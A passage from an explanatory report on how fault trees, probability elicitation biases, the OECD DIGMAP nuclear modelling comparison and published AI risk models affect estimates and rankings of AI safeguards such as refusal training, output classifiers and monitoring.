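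The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the remedy is weak. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the side they had examined in detail, and experience gave no protection. The planners had also committed to an answer before they saw the details, which may have made them reluctant to revise it. Since the hunter was fictional, nobody can tell which estimate was more accurate. Still, listing undrawn pathways before estimating the residual takes almost no effort, and it shifts estimates in the direction the car experiments suggest is needed.

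### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of these effects. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of A and B must be true, then:

Judged P(A) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "the classifier fails" has a support of 5 and "the classifier works" has a support of 95. The judged probability of failure is then 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. If describing three ways the classifier could fail raises the support for failure to 7.5, the judged probability rises to 7.5 ÷ 102.5, or about 0.073. Describing several ways the classifier could catch an attack would instead lower the judged probability of failure.

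Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write out what the theory assumes when A consists of two separate cases, A1 and A2:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The left-hand inequality means that spelling out the cases of A, or "unpacking" it, never reduces its support and may increase it, perhaps by reminding people of forgotten possibilities or making known ones more vivid. The right-hand inequality means that people give more total support when they judge the cases separately than when they judge them together. A fault tree usually requires separate judgments, because each basic event gets its own probability and the software combines them.

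The same logic applies when people judge one of several possibilities at a time. They group the others together as "not this one", and the group gets less support than its members would get separately. Suppose three pathways to harm each have a support of 1, and exactly one of them is responsible. If grouping two of them reduces their combined support by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, people judge each pathway's probability to be 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 0.40, and the three probabilities add up to 1.2. Brenner and Koehler report that many studies have found totals above 1, among experts as well as non-experts.

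More information can make people's probability estimates less consistent. In one experiment that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each suspect was to be guilty. The probabilities added up to a higher total when the text contained stronger evidence against every suspect. One explanation is that a strong case against one suspect gives people less reason to consider the others individually. A developer who collected vivid evidence about every pathway could therefore get less consistent estimates.

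Some ways of asking reduce the problem. When people compare two specific possibilities, the probabilities they give usually add up to about 1, since neither possibility groups several others together. Tversky and Koehler also found that totals were less inflated when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking for frequencies doesn't solve the problem of missing branches. The car experiment asked about "every 100 times" a trip was delayed, and most of the missing branches' share still disappeared.

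### When unpacking lowers the estimate

The left-hand inequality holds less reliably than the theory requires. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students judged, among other events, how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Some students saw that wording, while others saw the same event described with either "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

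Across the questions, estimates for the plain version averaged 56.2 out of 100. Naming a typical example (the tarantulas) gave nearly the same average, 57.3, while naming an untypical one (the horses) lowered it to 44.6. Students who had memorised a list containing the untypical example beforehand gave 55.0, so having the example in mind wasn't enough to lower the estimate unless the question named it.

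Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people read a category narrowly, as its typical members, so naming a typical member doesn't raise the probability they give, while naming an atypical one lowers it because that member seems unlikely. One of their earlier experiments found the same pattern with causes of death. Students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

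People may underestimate the probability of an OR gate because they average its inputs when they should add them. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which is impossible. The participants weren't misreading "or" as "one but not both", and their errors were consistent with averaging. For an OR gate with independent inputs of 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 0.075, about half the correct value of 0.145. This is a good reason to calculate a gate's output with software rather than ask people to estimate it.

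Most of these experiments concern a single judgment about a longer description, so they don't overturn the evidence for inflated totals. A fault tree combines separate judgments, and studies of separate judgments usually find that the total is too high. However, Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite work in which separate judgments came out too low when the evidence for each possibility was weak. An analyst who splits "the classifier fails" into an outage and a few rare languages could get a lower figure than one who judges the classifier as a whole, while an analyst who lists well-known jailbreaks could get a higher one. Because the error can go in either direction, a standard discount would not reliably correct for splitting.

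### The classifier judged in parts

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert judges the classifier (C) as a whole and says 0.05. Asked instead about coded text, rare languages and long conversations, the same expert says 0.03, 0.025 and 0.02. Each figure looks modest beside 0.05. If the three weaknesses are independent and sit under an OR gate, they combine to:

1 − 0.97 × 0.975 × 0.98 = 0.073

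The top-event probability rises 31 percent, from 0.0015 to 0.00196. The table compares the scores, with the classifier counted as one safeguard in both cases.

| Failure | FV, C judged whole | FV, C in parts | RAW, C judged whole | RAW, C in parts | Birnbaum, C judged whole | Birnbaum, C in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: refusal training | 0.667 | 0.746 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0146 |
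| C: output classifier | 0.667 | 0.746 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| M: account monitoring | 0.667 | 0.746 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.0050 | 0.0073 |
| W: weight security | 0.333 | 0.255 | 667 | 510 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The Birnbaum scores of refusal training and monitoring rise by nearly half, although nobody asked the expert anything new about either. The classifier's own Birnbaum score stays the same, and its risk achievement worth (RAW) falls. So the extra attention to the classifier makes every other serving safeguard look more important on these two measures.

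The order stays the same here, but it would change if the expert had considered five weaknesses and given each a probability of 0.022. Their combined probability would be 0.105, above refusal training's 0.1, so refusal training would move ahead of the classifier on both RAW and Birnbaum importance.

Whole-safeguard scores don't help with this, since they assume that the safeguard's total stays the same. Splitting every safeguard to the same level of detail doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the estimates for R, C and M all rose by 46 percent, their order would stay the same, but their joint failure would become about three times as likely. Weight security's FV would then drop from 0.333 to 0.138 if its own probability did not change.

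The 0.073 estimate may be biased, or it may be better than 0.05 because the expert had forgotten about rare languages until someone mentioned them. Support theory predicts that the two estimates will differ, but only test results could show which is more accurate.

### Long chains under an AND gate

A long AND gate usually raises the opposite worry, that the total comes out too low. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough required steps, giving each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplying. In a well-known case, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, roughly the product of six stages at even odds. Trump won, but one surprise can't prove that the estimate was wrong.

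Small errors compound quickly in such a chain. Suppose an attacker has to complete five steps to get past the classifier. Each step needs a probability of 0.55 for the total to be 0.05. If a cautious expert gives 0.4 for each step, the total is 0.01. Each estimate is 27 percent too low, but their product is 80 percent too low. This reverses the FV ranking in the example tree. The FV of the three serving safeguards falls from 0.667 to 0.29, while that of weight security rises from 0.333 to 0.71.

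The error arises partly because people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1, even when it would almost certainly follow from the earlier ones. They also judge each step on its own, without assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. If half of all attackers are skilled and complete any step with probability 0.8, while the rest complete it with probability 0.1, the average for one step is 0.45. Multiplying that average across five steps gives 0.018. The true probability of completing all five is 0.16, nearly nine times as high, because anyone who gets through the first step is probably skilled. A chain can also leave out ways around a step, which is another case of the missing-pathway problem.

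A very low product of the step probabilities may still be correct. If every step is necessary, the total can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step. A single judgment of the whole scenario is also an unreliable standard of comparison, because people often find a detailed story more believable than they should. They may commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more likely than B alone. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a comparison of such judgments in which people broke the rules of probability 58.5 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 18.8 percent of the time. Dividing a vivid scenario into steps can correct this kind of mistake.

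The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If an analyst lists ten things that must all go right for a system to stay safe, and gives each a probability of 0.9, the result is a 35 percent chance of safety and a 65 percent chance of harm. A long chain lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the analyst describes as a chain, so it can raise the estimate of harm as well as lower it.

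The number of steps is a poor reason to reject an estimate. A more useful check is to ask the expert again for the probability of each step, stating in the question that the earlier steps succeeded, and then to ask separately for the probability of the whole chain. If the step probabilities multiply to 0.01 but the expert gives 0.05 for the whole chain, the two answers are inconsistent, and discussing the difference may show which step caused it.

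### Language models as the experts

Some risk modellers now ask language models instead of human experts for probabilities. The models' estimates are also inconsistent, but not reliably in the same ways as people's.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. It used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. It asked the models about each label separately, about that label's negation, about the other two labels together, and about which of the three applied.

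Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, much like the inflated totals people give. Its probability for the same label differed by 0.09, on average, between the yes/no question and the question that offered all three. Qwen3.8-27B didn't show the inflated total. Neither model showed the unpacking effect, which is giving "one of these two labels" a higher probability than "not the third label".

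Qwen3.8-27B instead rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when Li and colleagues read its probabilities from the first word of its answer. The two probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average, rather than 1. When the researchers asked the model to write out its probabilities, the average total was slightly above 1. The direction of the error depended on how they obtained the probabilities, so a correction worked out for people, or for another model, could make the estimates worse.

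The form of a request can change a model's estimates even when the question stays the same. Jhang asked models for several candidate estimates and, in some versions, for a weight on each. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Whether Jhang then used the weights to average the candidates changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights, which changed the estimates themselves. For questions with three exhaustive options, asking for all three probabilities at once and rescaling them to add up to 1 reduced one measure of error, but with no confirmed gain in accuracy.

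Neither study involved safeguards or fault trees, so the size of these effects for AI risk estimates is unknown. But the checks that Li and colleagues used don't require knowing the correct answers, so they can be used for events that have never happened. An analyst could ask a model, in separate conversations, how likely the classifier is to fail, how likely it is to work, and how likely each of its weaknesses is. If the replies are 0.05 for failing, 0.85 for working (which implies 0.15 for failing), and a set of weaknesses that combine to 0.073, the analyst has three different estimates of the same probability in the tree.

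## What happens when several teams model the same system

An analyst who redraws an invented tree can pick whichever version shows the largest effect. A fairer test gives several teams the same system and lets each build its own model. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran such a test, called DIGMAP, from 2017 to 2021. Six organisations from six countries modelled the same fictional nuclear plant. Their estimates of the total risk were close, but they disagreed about what caused it.

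The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) contains the full record. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) adds the teams' later reflections. I&C stands for instrumentation and control, and PSA (probabilistic safety assessment) is another name for PRA.

### The plant and the shared inputs

Tyrväinen's study of false signals extended the DIGMAP benchmark. The benchmark's digital protection system can shut down the reactor and start emergency equipment. It has four identical divisions in separate places, each with two subsystems, A and B, that handle different signals. In each subsystem, a processing unit compares sensor readings with a limit, and a voting unit triggers action if at least two of the four divisions signal for it. The shutdown signal can come through either subsystem, but the signal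 to lower the reactor's pressure comes only through A.

The units consist of modules such as input cards, processors and communication links. Every module has hardware and platform software, and the processors also run application software. Automatic tests find some hardware faults within a fraction of a second and others within a day, but some stay hidden until the full test that staff carry out every six months.

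The Nordic project behind the plant had already used its own version to study how the level of detail, the treatment of common cause failures and the voting rules affect results. The levels of detail came from DIGREL, an earlier agency project that finished in 2014, which defined five: the whole protection system, the division, the unit, the module and the basic component. The DIGMAP teams went no lower than the module because modelling single components would have made the trees extremely complex.

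The teams analysed one accident, the loss of the main feedwater supply, and assumed it happens once in 20 years. The top event was core damage. The teams used the same invented failure rates and the same model of the pumps, valves and other mechanical parts, so only their models of the protection system could differ.

### From 64 basic events to 5,857

EDF, the French electricity company, used the fewest basic events, 64. It merged all failures that had the same effect on the whole system, whether they began in hardware or software. One basic event, "failure of the whole system", covered almost everything that mattered. EDF calculated that event's probability in a spreadsheet outside the fault tree.

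VTT used 72 basic events. It combined the hardware faults of each type of module but kept module types separate from each other and hardware separate from software. Like EDF, it modelled only common cause failures, not failures of single modules.

The German organisation GRS used 460. It merged the hardware and software inside each unit, separated failures that the system would detect immediately from those it wouldn't, and then added common cause failures between units.

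The other three teams put nearly every detail into the tree. KAERI in South Korea used 2,664 basic events, NRG in the Netherlands 5,546 and ÚJV in Czechia 5,857. The software generated most of these events, because each combination of modules that could fail together became a separate event.

These differences made it hard to compare what each part of the system contributed. The teams exchanged their 100 largest minimal cut sets for each result and then had to regroup them. For example, VTT's model had one basic event, with a probability of 0.0000079, for a common cause failure of the processors in the processing units that disables both subsystems. In NRG's model, the same failure was spread over 26 cut sets, which added up to 0.0000068. KAERI's list contained only 11 of the corresponding cut sets, adding up to 0.0000047, because the rest were too small to reach the top 100. The largest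 cut set in either model had a probability of 0.0000015, about a fifth of VTT's figure, so comparing the lists line by line would have made processors look much less important in the NRG and KAERI models.

EDF had the opposite problem and had to split its one large event into contributions from different modules. GRS's results needed the most conversion because its basic events mixed hardware and software. Porthin and colleagues say the comparison was possible in practice only because the teams had agreed on a naming system for basic events. The comparison also exposed simple mistakes, including failure rates entered per hour instead of per day.

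EDF merged several failures into one event, "failure of the whole system". An appendix to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report gives this event a Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) of 0.197 and a risk achievement worth (RAW) of 791. If EDF had listed the event's parts separately, the largest, a shared fault in the voting software, would have had an FV of about 0.08, below the 0.1 threshold that some nuclear operators use. Its RAW would still have been 791. The OR split of the classifier had the same effect, but professionals built EDF's model.

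### Similar totals, different causes

The table gives the main results, with core damage per million reactor-years and signal failures per 10,000 demands. The protection system's part is the core damage figure minus the 50.8 that comes from the shared mechanical model.

| Team | Basic events | Core damage | Protection system's part | Shutdown signal fails | Pressure signal fails | Software's share of protection system loss |
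|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | 64 | 63.3 | 12.5 | 2.50 | 5.27 | 66–70% |
| VTT | 72 | 63.2 | 12.4 | 2.37 | 5.10 | 66–70% |
| GRS | 460 | 66.8 | 16.0 | 3.21 | 3.44 | under 4% |
| KAERI | 2,664 | 62.8 | 12.0 | 2.38 | 4.77 | 66–70% |
| NRG | 5,546 | 77.8 | 27.0 | 5.40 | 7.77 | 29% |
| ÚJV | 5,857 | 73.0 | 22.2 | 4.50 | 6.30 | 15% |

The highest core damage frequency is only 1.24 times the lowest, partly because all the teams used the same mechanical model, which accounts for 65 to 81 percent of each total. The part they modelled separately varies by a factor of 2.25, and the signal failure probabilities vary by similar amounts.

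The number of basic events doesn't explain the spread. EDF, VTT and KAERI got core damage results within 1 percent of one another, although KAERI used about 40 times as many basic events as EDF. KAERI and NRG both built very detailed models, but their totals were the lowest and highest.

Three of the teams' models would have led an engineer with money for one improvement to spend it on software, and the other three on hardware. For EDF, VTT and KAERI, the largest cause of losing the whole protection system was a shared fault in the voting software. For NRG and ÚJV it was the hardware of the input cards, and for GRS it was the hardware of the communication links.

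Whether the protection system ranks above the pumps also depends on the model. Two of the plant's pumps have no backup, and each contributes about 24 per million reactor-years in every model. The protection system as a whole ranks above both pumps in NRG's model, where it contributes 27.0, and below them in the other five.

### Why the causes differed

The plant has 16 identical input cards, which can fail together in 65,535 combinations. No team's software could handle them all. NRG and ÚJV used a shortcut in their software that treats any failure of four or more cards as a failure of all 16. But at least six cards must fail before both subsystems are lost, and EDF calculated that only 64 of the 8,008 possible sets of six would do it. The shortcut gave the cards a common cause failure probability of 0.00033, compared with 0.000026 for EDF and VTT, which had worked out the combinations in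 spreadsheets. KAERI treated the 16 cards as eight pairs and got 0.000022.

ÚJV also interpreted the shared software data differently. The teams had agreed on a failure probability of 0.0001 for application software. ÚJV took this as the total for a subsystem and divided it between the processing and voting units, while the other teams applied the full figure to each unit.

GRS combined hardware and software failures into single events before accounting for shared failures, and this order affected its results. Most teams assumed that a software fault would appear in every copy of the same program, so they treated the whole software failure probability as shared, but only a small fraction of hardware failures. GRS had to apply one fraction, about 4 percent, to both. Compared with EDF's model, this made shared faults in the voting software about 24 times less likely and shared hardware failures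 of the voting units' communication links about 12 times more likely.

These two differences partly cancelled out in GRS's total. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the hardware assumption raised the core damage frequency by 11.5 per million reactor-years and the software assumption lowered it by 7.45. GRS's total was therefore only 6 percent above EDF's, even though GRS ranked hardware and software in the opposite order.

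When the agency adjusted every model for these known differences, all six totals fell between 62.8 and 62.9. It concluded that results are essentially the same at any level of detail if the modelling is correct and the assumptions match. That conclusion fits EDF, VTT and KAERI. For the other teams, the way they handled detail affected which assumptions they could make. GRS merged too early to treat hardware and software differently. NRG and ÚJV wanted to keep every calculation inside the main model, so they relied on a shortcut in the modelling software. EDF merged even more than GRS, but only after calculating the shared failures separately.

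Also, the close agreement after adjustment shows only that the agency could explain the differences. A plant operator who had commissioned only one model would not have had five others to adjust it against.

### "Extreme variability" in common cause groups

The teams settled their largest disagreement before producing the results in the table. Before calculating common cause failures, an analyst has to decide which components could fail from the same cause. The analyst could group all the processors because they are the same product, separate those that do different jobs, or group only those that handle the same signals. In DIGMAP's first comparison, these choices led to what Porthin and colleagues call "extreme variability" in the results. This would have kept the teams from learning anything about their other choices, so they agreed on one cautious set of groups.

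The teams don't give figures for the original spread, but they later tested how much one of the most influential choices affected the results. This choice was whether a single cause could disable both subsystems. In the agreed version it could, because A and B use the same hardware and platform software. The teams then recalculated everything as if the subsystems were completely independent.

| Result | Shared causes possible | Subsystems independent |
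|---|---|---|
| Core damage, per million reactor-years | 62.8–77.8 | 50.8–51.0 |
| Shutdown signal fails, per 10,000 demands | 2.37–5.40 | 0.0012–0.0034 |
| Pressure signal fails, per 10,000 demands | 3.44–7.77 | 3.50–5.25 |

The shutdown signal became about a thousand times more reliable, although the failure rate of every module stayed the same. The pressure signal hardly changed for most teams, because it uses only subsystem A and so has no second subsystem to share a weakness with. In EDF's model, the protection system's share of core damage fell from 20 percent to 0.14 percent. The choice between these two sets of groups therefore decides whether the protection system is one of the plant's main risks or can almost be ignored. In the example tree, the shared weakness J had a similar effect, but it only doubled the total.

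Porthin and colleagues write that both views had their merits. They think narrow groups can assume too much independence, while cautious groups become too large to calculate and overstate the risk by an unknown amount. The teams' shared hardware parameters came mainly from experience with older, analogue equipment. The participants also discussed whether platform software in the two subsystems might be partly independent, since the subsystems run different functions.

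When EDF replaced the agreed parameters with ones it considered more realistic, the protection system's contribution to core damage frequency fell by 46 percent, from 12.5 to 6.7 per million reactor-years. That change is much larger than the differences between EDF, VTT and KAERI in the main results, so much of the three teams' close agreement came from their shared assumptions.

The teams also adjusted the failure rates of the mechanical parts after seeing early results, to keep a reasonable balance between mechanical and digital failures. They did this because the simplified plant had four divisions of electronics but no backup pumps. As a result, DIGMAP can't show whether pumps or protection systems matter more in real plants.

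### Results that moved and results that didn't

Some modelling details made almost no difference. Four teams modelled how the protection system changes its voting rule when it detects a failed processing unit. This contributed less than 0.0001 percent of core damage, mainly because the teams assumed that staff repair detected failures within eight hours. Removing failures of the testing equipment from VTT's model lowered core damage by only 0.16 percent. An analyst could leave out both details without changing any important ranking, at least for this accident.

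The value of the tests depended on the model. When the teams removed the daily tests and then the automatic ones, the second step raised the core damage frequency by about 11 per million reactor-years in VTT's model and 53 in NRG's. The automatic tests looked almost five times as valuable in NRG's model because they find many input card faults, and NRG had overestimated shared failures of those cards.

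Assuming more independence lowered the estimated risk in one model and raised it in another. VTT treated the software that processes each signal as independent, and its estimate for core damage fell from 63.2 to 58.2. EDF extended the assumption to the voting software that starts each safety function, and its estimate rose from 68.4 to 73.1, even though the shutdown signal became more reliable. After the loss of feedwater, the failure of any one of three safety functions is enough to damage the core. These functions are under an OR gate, so independent faults give the plant several separate chances to fail, while a single fault shared by all three counts only once.

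Lowering the software failure probabilities below the agreed values changed the results little, because hardware and mechanical failures remained. In most models, software failures dominated the results once their probability reached about 0.001, ten times the agreed value for application software. Because there is no accepted way to estimate these probabilities, the agency recommends testing a range of values.

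### The follow-up study

DIGMAP modeled a simple plant and left out false signals. A successor, DIGMORE, began in 2022 with a more realistic design, including backup systems and the devices that determine which command takes priority. In one DIGMORE model, the most important failures of the control and protection systems were false signals that stop the main feedwater supply. Among failures to start safety equipment, those of the priority devices mattered most, because these devices had less redundancy and diversity than the other systems.

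Comparing the DIGMORE models also showed that the beta-factor model, a common shortcut, can underestimate risk, although engineers usually consider it cautious. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component in a group, so it leaves out shared causes that disable exactly two. Those causes matter when two failures are enough to defeat the system. Whether an assumption is cautious therefore depends on how many failures the system can tolerate.

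### How far this applies to AI safeguards

DIGMAP is good evidence that teams can agree on a total but disagree on a ranking. This can also happen in the example tree. Suppose one team gives the joint failure of refusal training, the classifier and monitoring a probability of 0.001 and weight theft 0.0005, while another team swaps these invented figures. Both get a top-event probability of 0.0015, but the FV of weight security is 0.333 for the first team and 0.667 for the second, so they disagree about which safeguard to improve first.

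GRS's difficulty could also arise with AI safeguards. An output classifier might fail because of an outage or because it doesn't recognise a type of attack. Refusal training could easily miss the same type of attack, but the classifier's outage is unlikely to affect it. If an analyst merges both causes into "the classifier fails" and then assumes that a tenth of its failures are shared with other safeguards, that fraction is applied to outages and unrecognised attacks alike. The analyst should estimate the shared fraction for each cause before merging them.

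DIGMAP's numbers don't transfer to AI safeguards, because its teams had advantages that analysts of those safeguards lack. The teams had a fixed design, and they could see from it exactly which combinations of modules would defeat the system. Nobody has a comparable diagram of the weaknesses that a classifier shares with refusal training. The teams also agreed on failure rates, which removed the effects of layout on people's judgments, and they were given the accident sequence, so they couldn't disagree about which pathways to include. The faults in their plant occurred at random, while an attacker looks for the one weakness that defeats several safeguards.

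Most of these differences suggest that independent teams would disagree more about AI safeguards than the DIGMAP teams did about a reactor. One difference suggests they would disagree less, because a tree with four safeguards doesn't involve the difficulty of calculating 65,535 combinations of input cards. But the largest disagreement in DIGMAP was over whether two subsystems could fail from the same cause, and that disagreement can arise with only two safeguards.

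## Structural choices in published AI risk models

The DIGMAP teams all modelled the same plant, but teams that model AI risk have no shared design to work from. They differ in what they count as a step, how they join the steps and which harms they include.

In 2017 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early model of how self-improving AI might cause a catastrophe. They combined fault trees with influence diagrams, which also show the decisions people could make, and offered the model as a basis for later calculations. More recent teams have mostly chosen other formats.

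### Four models and their units of detail

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They doubt that ordinary fault trees are enough for this. Engineers can't divide a neural network into components and combine their failure rates, as they can with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, and an AI system may find routes to failure that the tree omits. The first objection applies mainly to the inside of a model, since the safeguards in the example tree are separate enough for a developer to test each one.

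Because failure data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Bands avoid false precision but can hide a change in how safeguards rank. In the example tree, adding the shared weakness J raised the top-event probability from 0.0015 to 0.0032 and moved account monitoring to the top of the Fussell-Vesely ranking. Both probabilities lie between 0.001 and 0.01, so an assessor using that range as a band would record the same likelihood for both.

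*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a suggestion by Wisakanto and colleagues to multiply just three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. In the example, refusal training, the output classifier and monitoring would all affect the probability of misuse, so a three-factor model couldn't rank them.

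Murray's team at SaferAI, a research organisation, uses more steps. It multiplies the number of attacks attempted in a given period by the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack causes. The team models the probability of success in the most detail, breaking it down in a process similar to fault tree analysis and generally stopping once an expert could estimate each step.

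The same team applied this method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and measured harm in dollars. The methodology paper's taxonomies of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations, and the team favoured scenarios that were common, realistic and likely to show AI making a difference. The last criterion suits a study of AI's effects, but it means the nine scenarios can't show how often AI makes no difference.

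The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, for the steps. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, each an objective such as getting into a network, and divides them into more specific techniques. The team considered drawing an attack tree for one typical network but decided against it because data on specific networks are sparse, one network can't represent a whole class, and the tree would need too many expert estimates.

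In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network instead of a fault tree, which they think is too static for AI systems that keep changing. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the states of the variables that point to it. A fault tree is a special case in which each event either happens or doesn't, and the gates supply the probabilities. Their illustrative network for phishing includes the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

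The extra flexibility requires more probabilities. A variable with five inputs needs probabilities for 32 combinations if each input has two states, and for 1,024 if each has four.

| Model | Unit of detail | How steps combine | Scope | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Aspects of an AI system | Causal pathways with banded estimates | Harms to society from an AI system | Each stage depends on the one before |
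| Murray and colleagues, methodology | Steps an expert can estimate | Gates inside a Bayesian network | Representative scenarios in one area of risk | Steps depend on earlier ones, but alternative routes are independent |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber models | ATT&CK tactics, sometimes techniques | Every included tactic has to succeed | Nine attack scenarios, economic harm | Each tactic depends on the previous one |
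| Jackson and colleagues, phishing network | Variables with several possible states | Tables of conditional probabilities | An employee opens a malicious email | Wherever the modeller draws an arrow |

### Joining the steps

In each cyber model, an attack succeeds only if every tactic succeeds, so the tactics form a single AND gate. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and they treat each tactic as either succeeding or failing. They acknowledge that this misses partial successes and tactics that help an attacker but aren't essential.

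In some published AI risk models, experts estimate how likely each tactic is to succeed given that the previous one did. This reduces the error from multiplying unconditional averages along a chain. It removes the error only if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones, and attackers don't always follow the order in which the tactics are catalogued. Fixing the type of attacker in each scenario also reduces the error, because it narrows the differences in skill that make tactics succeed or fail together.

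The models don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack that works. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* similarly objected that the number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable. The commenter thought that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more informative than multiplying estimates of its parts.

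A direct estimate could allow for this feedback, but it wouldn't show which part of the attack to defend. The feedback also affects rankings. Suppose AI triples the probability of success, and the better odds then double the number of attackers, so harm rises sixfold. In a model with separate factors, part of that increase would count as the effect of "more attackers", although keeping the attack as difficult as before would have prevented all of it.

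When a tactic has several techniques, the team combines them with an AND, OR or CHOICE gate. CHOICE is for cases where any one technique would work but the attacker can try only one. Suppose two techniques succeed with invented probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The tactic then succeeds with probability 0.44 under an OR gate, where the attacker can try both, but only 0.25 under a CHOICE gate if the attacker picks at random. If the attack's only other step has a probability of 0.4, changing the gate from OR to CHOICE makes the tactic the harder of the two steps instead of the easier.

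Builders of Bayesian networks normally add a "leak" to such gates, the probability of success by a route the model omits. It serves the same purpose as the residual event in a fault tree. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. If an expert estimated the overall probability of success for the tactic above at 0.5, the two techniques under the OR gate would account for only 0.44. Adding a leak of 0.107 to the gate would raise the total to 0.5.

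None of the four safeguards in the example tree appears in the cyber models. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers can get around current safeguards or use modified open-weight models. They suggest later adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This single factor would combine refusal training, the classifier, monitoring and weight security, so the model could be used to estimate how much the safeguards matter together, but not which one to improve.

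### How a choice of steps moves a bottleneck

Risk modellers often look for the bottleneck of an attack, the step that holds attackers back the most. Murray and colleagues want their models to reveal bottlenecks so that defenders can decide where to spend money.

Suppose an attack has three steps that must all succeed, with invented probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.064. The second step looks like the bottleneck because it is the least likely to succeed. If AI made that step certain to succeed, the attack would become 5 times as likely to succeed, compared with 2.5 times for the first step and 1.25 times for the third.

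Another analyst splits the second step into three equally difficult steps, each with a probability of 0.585. The attack still succeeds with probability 0.064, but the first step, at 0.4, is now the least likely to succeed. Making any one of the three new steps certain would make the attack only 1.7 times as likely to succeed. Even a split into two equally difficult steps would have moved the bottleneck to the first step, since each would have a probability of 0.447. Splitting the classifier under an AND gate had the same effect, though that split involved a developer's safeguards rather than an attacker's steps.

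Halving any one probability has the same effect on the total, as it does for the safeguards under the AND gate. The bottleneck therefore matters more to a defender who can only lower a probability by a fixed amount than to one who can halve it.

Even when steps are measured by the resources they take, whether one counts as a bottleneck can depend on how many steps the model has. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. The study used the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of seven attack stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. If all seven stages took equal resources, each would take about 14 percent and count as a bottleneck, but an attack split evenly across ATT&CK's 14 tactics would have no bottlenecks, because each tactic would take only about 7 percent.

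### Importance scores in the cyber models

Of the four models in the table, the cyber models come closest to reporting an importance ranking. Jackson and colleagues explain that a Bayesian network could show which defence reduces risk the most, but don't report such a result. Wisakanto and colleagues summarise their estimates in a report card of risk levels.

Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors. They ask how much of AI's effect on risk comes from each step. Because the steps multiply, the method reduces to comparing logarithms:

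Share of a step = log(probability with AI ÷ probability without AI) ÷ (the sum of the sizes of these logs over all steps)

"Size" here means ignoring any minus sign. A step that AI makes harder gets a negative share.

In the three-step attack, suppose AI raises the first probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4, and leaves the third at 0.8. The attack becomes three times as likely. The second step gets 63 percent of the credit and the first gets 37 percent. If the analyst splits the second step into three equal steps, each gets 21 percent, so the first step now ranks highest. The analyst can still recover the original step's 63 percent by adding up the scores of its parts, which didn't work for Fussell-Vesely importance under an AND gate.

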